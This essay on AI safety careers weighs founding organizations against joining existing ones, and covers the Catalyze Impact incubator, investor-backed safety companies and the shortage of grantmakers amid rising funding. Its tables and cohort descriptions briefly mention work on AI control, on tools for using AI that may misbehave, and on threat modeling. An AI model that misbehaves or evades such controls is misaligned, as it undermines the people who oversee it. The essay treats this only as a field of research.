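80,000 Hours has recommended founding for years. Its topic archive dates the first version of its founder review to November 2021 and lists both founding and operations among its top-recommended careers. In the September 2023 version, *Founder of new projects tackling top problems*, Todd described founding as finding a gap in an important area, investigating a solution, and then building an organization through strategy, hiring, management and culture, ideally one that could continue without its founder. The review covered pressing global problems in general, not AI safety specifically.

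Kidd complained in *AI safety undervalues founders* that this review "feels like a stub". He wanted career advisers to treat both field-building and founding an AI safety organization as first-class careers. 80,000 Hours now has a full review of field-building and includes it among its AI-focused paths. Founding still has a general page, now called "Founding new organisations", which the site menu lists under "Other top paths", beside journalism and pandemic prevention.

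The field-building review gives founders more attention. In it, 80,000 Hours writes that the field needs founders and builders, who can be recent graduates, to try promising ideas that nobody has seriously attempted. It also endorses a claim by Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. She thinks many of the marginal hires at larger research and policy organizations could found, or be early employees of, organizations that build the field's capacity, and that they would do more good that way.

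The review of scaling instead urges experienced managers to build up existing organizations, and mentions founding only briefly, in a list of the path's potential downsides. The two reviews are compatible if they concern different people. A larger organization loses little when a marginal researcher leaves, because it can easily find a replacement, but it may search for months for a new chief operating officer.

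Todd said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* in May 2026 that he saw both important gaps for new organizations to fill and good organizations that people could join and strengthen. He said entrepreneurial people are often somewhat biased against joining, because creating something from nothing is more satisfying than making an existing organization 5% more effective. He advised considering both, but said founding was probably not for most people.

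If everyone's work is equally valuable, his 5% improvement would add as much at a 60-person organization as a new group of three people, which was the median size of the recently founded technical groups on McAleese's list. This comparison overstates the value of joining, though, if the organization could have hired somebody else who would have made it 4% more effective.

On the whole, 80,000 Hours has changed its presentation more than its advice. It recommended both founding organizations and working in operations before 2026, and it still does. The newer reviews have much more on AI safety and on why senior managers are so hard to find, but they don't include advice on whether to start an organization or join one.

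### Competition for the same people

That decision is hardest for the people both sides want most. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that someone who has scaled organizations and understands AI safety well may also be well suited to founding one. In 2023, Todd likewise described founding as including strategy, hiring and management, the skills that growing organizations now struggle to find.

In the invented team, two senior researchers and a manager could support 12 juniors. If one of the researchers leaves to found a new group, the old team can support six. The founder, who has no manager, can support three, but only if raising money and running the organization take no time away from supervision. Together, the two organizations can support at most nine juniors, three fewer than the original team.

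The result would be different if the founder came from one of the large organizations that Teichman heard about, where people had time to supervise more staff but weren't allowed to hire them. Starting a new organization would let the founder use that time. It could also be worth losing a few posts to pursue an important idea that no existing organization would take up.

The conflict is sharper for experienced operators. 80,000 Hours' ideal candidate might have led operations while an organization grew from 30 employees to 100 or more. A first-time founder badly needs a partner like that, and so do established organizations trying to double their staff.

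## Whether new organizations can be launched and funded well

Losing a few staff positions at an established organization could be worthwhile if the new one lasts and does good work. That depends on whether founders can get the help they need at the start and whether funders can recognize and fund promising projects.

### Catalyze Impact's first program

Catalyze Impact is an incubator for AI safety organizations. When it first sought funding in 2023, it gave largely the same reasons as Hobbhahn, that there were too few research posts and that existing organizations were growing too slowly. Kidd was on its advisory board and Magdalena Wache on its main board, so their arguments for new organizations aren't fully independent of Catalyze's.

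The plan was to bring together up to 20 people, both researchers with an idea for an organization and generalists who had run projects or companies. In the first month they would take online classes and do assignments together, so they could learn whom they worked well with. They would then spend two months in London, where they would choose co-founders, get advice from mentors and finally present their plans to possible funders.

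For nonprofits, these funders are a circle of donors who can each give at least $15,000 a year. For companies, they are a separate network of investors. Catalyze Impact expected the donors to consider three to six proposals in each of two yearly rounds, and to provide about $50,000 to $300,000 per organization. Hobbhahn had suggested $100,000 to $300,000 per person, so even the largest of these grants would support only one to three people for a year.

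Catalyze Impact originally asked for $635,000. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000 for a modified program, and about 130 people had expressed interest. The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025, and Catalyze then introduced eleven organizations that had taken part. Anchor Research, which tests how AI agents behave over days or weeks, sought $50,000 to $200,000. TamperSec, a hardware security company, sought up to $1.5 million to expand its engineering and $500,000 more to make hardware security more transparent.

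Catalyze later singled out three organizations as promising and reported what its donors had given them.

| | Work | Amount sought | Early donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luthien | Tools for safely using AI that may misbehave | $500,000 | Nearly $190,000 |
| Coordinal Research | Automating AI safety research | $500,000 | $110,000 |
| Wiser Human | Modeling threats from AI and testing safeguards | $400,000 | $15,000 |

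Coordinal's two founders had appeared among the eleven with separate projects, one seeking $400,000 and the other $100,000, before they joined to form it. Together, the three organizations had raised less than a quarter of what they wanted, and Catalyze presumably didn't choose its weakest examples. Catalyze originally aimed for at least 30% of its organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, which would mean four of the eleven. These three were far from that, though Luthien had raised its money within two months of starting.

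Co-founder matching has also had modest results. At least seven of the eleven organizations listed only one founder when Catalyze introduced them. Coordinal's example suggests that some matches take longer, but that match also merged two projects.

On average, participants thought Catalyze's program had saved them about 11 months, and 85% rated their time in London as at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. These ratings may be too high, since people tend to be generous about free help they have just received. One of Coordinal's founders couldn't imagine the organization existing without Catalyze, while TamperSec's founder had been working on his company full-time before the program began. Catalyze probably created some organizations and sped up others. It matters more how many of them last, which can't be judged from the first few months of results.

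When Catalyze announced its plans, one commenter liked the idea but worried that it would mostly produce organizations working on ideas that funders already understand, since those would still tend to be the easiest to start. A team with an unfamiliar approach might have little to show after six months, so the commenter thought such a team would need at least two years of guaranteed money. The commenter also warned that people who quickly build a mediocre organization might otherwise have slowly built a great one.

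This worry is reasonable, since Catalyze planned to favor proposals with a clear path to impact, room to grow and the approval of an expert panel. The cohort was still fairly varied, and included a company building detailed models of the brain and a nonprofit that protects whistleblowers at AI companies. But two of the three organizations Catalyze highlighted work on AI control, an approach that the established nonprofit Redwood Research had pioneered.

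### Founders who start companies

A founder with something to sell can raise money from investors, which leaves more donations for everyone else. Kidd's post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, recommends several programs for these founders, including Seldon Lab and Entrepreneur First's def/acc (short for "defensive acceleration", the idea of building protective technology faster). Kidd also notes that Y Combinator, the best-known startup incubator, has backed several companies in AI security and interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

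TamperSec shows the appeal of new organizations. It is developing a box that fits onto existing AI servers, detects tiny physical changes and erases a secret key if someone tampers with the hardware. Companies could buy the box to protect their models, and governments could use it to check that others were keeping to an AI treaty. Def/acc, Catalyze and two other funders or programs supported TamperSec. Several of them could count it among their successes, so adding up the incubators' lists would overstate the number of new organizations.

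Goodfire, an interpretability company, shows that a safety-related business can grow on investors' money. Kidd credits Halcyon Futures, which supports founders, with helping to launch it. Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce accounted for much of the staff at the young technical groups on McAleese's list. But interpretability is unusually easy to sell, because customers may want to understand and improve their models whether or not they worry about catastrophe. Few investors would expect a return from some other safety work, such as protecting whistleblowers.

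Catalyze told potential investors that the market for technology that makes AI safer to use and govern could reach $276 billion by 2030. Even if it does, customers will mostly pay to solve their own problems. Coefficient Giving warns founders in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a company's revenue won't necessarily track its effect on catastrophic risk. It is willing to fund public-benefit corporations, which have a social purpose in their charter, but expects this to take longer than funding nonprofits.

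Habryka was more pessimistic. He expected new founders to end up selling training environments to the big AI companies. These are simulated tasks on which a model practices by trial and error, and they can make the model more capable. Selling them is tempting because someone who can build a realistic safety test for an AI agent can probably build a training task too, and AI companies have far more money than most buyers of safety tests. Habryka guessed that such businesses make things worse, though he wasn't confident.

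Kidd replied that he knew of only two companies of this kind that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. That suggests such companies have been rare so far, but it's a weak test of the prediction because the 150 include many nonprofits, some of them founded long before anyone could make much money from training environments. Habryka said the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one or two years. A fairer test would be to track what the safety companies founded since 2025 end up selling.

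The count also depends on who qualifies as a safety founder. Habryka mainly cited the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, while Kidd mainly cited organizations such as Redwood, METR and Apollo. If Habryka's examples count, a few companies could easily matter more than the other 150 organizations combined.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Most safety nonprofits have to persuade a grantmaker, someone who assesses projects and decides or recommends which ones to fund. As early as 2019, some people in effective altruism argued that the movement had too few people to vet projects.

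Grantmakers responded cautiously when Hobbhahn called for new organizations in 2023. A senior program officer at Open Philanthropy said it wanted to spend more on AI safety and would be excited to fund some new groups. But the officer was very unsure how to approach starting research organizations, and warned that founders might not find it easy to raise money there. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants, said it was short of money and strategic direction. Even if its donations doubled, the fund would probably prioritize independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organizations.

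Much more money is available now. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects to exceed $1 billion for the year. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compiles rough figures for the main funders, but many of these figures are guesses based on public information.

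| | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Unknown | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | Unknown | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $30 million | 8 |
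| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $6 million | 1 |

Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate, and it leaves out program leaders and advisers, which may partly explain why the bulletin's staff numbers are higher. Jake Mendel, who works on Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants, said that when the organization isn't doing something people want, it's probably because nobody has had time to think about it much. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* quotes both. In it, Zurek also reports that Longview went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year and that Mendel's team tripled. She suspects the two teams couldn't grow much faster without hiring worse people. But Longview's giving is on course to grow almost sixfold.

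Funders have also complained about a shortage of founders. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that funders get no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support. His examples included better systems for reporting AI incidents and technology for verifying treaties. His team therefore practices "active grantmaking", in which it decides what kind of organization is missing, looks for a suitable founder and persuades that person to accept funding.

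Active grantmaking takes much more staff time than reading applications. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, acknowledged that founders were scarce too, but said grantmakers could find more of them by searching longer. If so, the shortage of founders is partly a shortage of grantmakers. But his team had to close an open call for proposals to free up staff, which made things harder for founders who already had their own ideas. One commenter with some incubator experience thought it was usually better to start one organization yourself than to get others to start a couple, because a vision is hard to pass on.

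*What's wrong with grantmaking* proposes that specialists identify gaps in the field and design projects to fill them in advance, so that a founder would mainly have to show that they could carry one out. At present an applicant has to work out what the field lacks, design a project to fix it and be the right person to run it, and the grantmaker has to judge all of this at once. The change could help experienced managers from other fields, who may be good at running an organization but not yet know what AI safety needs. However, it would not satisfy Habryka, who wants founders to understand the problem well enough to notice when the plan is wrong.

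### Do funders need so many grantmakers?

The writer Scott Alexander doubted Muehlhauser's account. He could immediately name five organizations, including Apollo, METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, he noted, hires people from the community for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. He asked why Coefficient Giving can't do the same if these people do the job well, and said the fund should stop if they do it badly.

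Muehlhauser answered that an organization that could use more money might not be among the best uses of it, might want other donors so that it depends less on Coefficient Giving, or might still be waiting in the queue. He also said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund responds to applications, while many of his new hires would work out strategy and look for founders. This explains why active grantmaking needs more staff, but it doesn't show that every grant needs so much investigation.

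Manifund, an online platform where outside experts make their own funding decisions, had one staff member in 2025, while Coefficient Giving had 70. Manifund still made slightly more grants that year than the public lists show for Coefficient Giving. Its average grant was only about $26,000, so a mistake costs little. This approach is sensible for letting an unknown founder try an idea for a few months, but not for giving away $20 million.

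Coefficient Giving can also train more grantmakers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a fellowship in which newcomers help investigate grants and plan new organizations. Muehlhauser said that four people his team hired straight from university, or during or after graduate school, had all directed a lot of money within 18 months. But he added that his team can take only so many junior people before it needs more experienced managers. Funders therefore face the same shortage of supervisors as the organizations they support.

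### Who benefits from more money

Suppose a grantmaker has 40 weeks a year for investigations. Renewing a grant to a familiar organization takes one week and investigating an unknown founder takes four, so there is time for 20 renewals and five founders. If the grant budget doubles, the easiest response is to double every grant. The familiar organizations grow, but the grantmaker can still investigate only five founders. Cutting each founder's investigation to two weeks would allow ten.

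A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator. The funder approved $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. It still says staff time is the main limit on its work.

Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, also went to a new organization, Resolution, which the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving leads. Together, Irving's and Tsimerman's organizations received more than the roughly $140 million that Coefficient Giving's staff recommended for two established ones, Redwood and Epoch AI. So extra money doesn't go only to existing organizations. But Tsimerman has won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and Irving is well known in the field. Funders have little time to investigate, so they have good reason to prefer people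 whose ability is already obvious. We can therefore learn little from these grants about the chances of a capable founder whom funders don't know.

Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's first open call for founders, could improve those chances. It launched in September 2026 with talent scouts, workshops and a reward for referring successful founders. People can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, even before setting up a legal entity. Larger grants run from $2 million to over $200 million. The smallest awards fall within the range Catalyze expected from its donors, so incubators may now be most useful for matching co-founders and helping them make a good case for funding.

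Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every applicant, and may close its call for applications if too many people respond. It also doesn't think everyone with a good idea should found an organization. It advises applicants to talk first to people already doing similar work, because an existing organization may have the expertise, relationships or scarce resources that a project needs. Applicants can instead ask for money to start a new team at an existing organization. This is a sensible option for many people, since they can pursue a new idea without building an organization around it.

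### The money from Anthropic

The biggest change in funding may be still to come. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described the next wave of donations as dependent on AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic went public on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026), the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If the 5% refers to the whole company, it was worth about $75 billion at that valuation.

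AI safety will get only part of this money, and the founders' pledges aren't legally binding. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that grantmakers' limited capacity could delay much of the new money for years, just when AI is advancing fastest. 80,000 Hours isn't neutral, since it gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, but the growth in giving and staff supports its warning.

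The money could also disappear if AI companies lose much of their value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost around 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted would put the chance above 10%. Chen suspects that older funders are also heavily exposed to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, has an early investment in Anthropic worth billions, according to a New York Times article quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

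A crash would hurt most safety nonprofits, but new ones would probably suffer most because they have had little time to save money or find other donors. Founders can reduce that risk by raising two or three years of funding before they hire many people.
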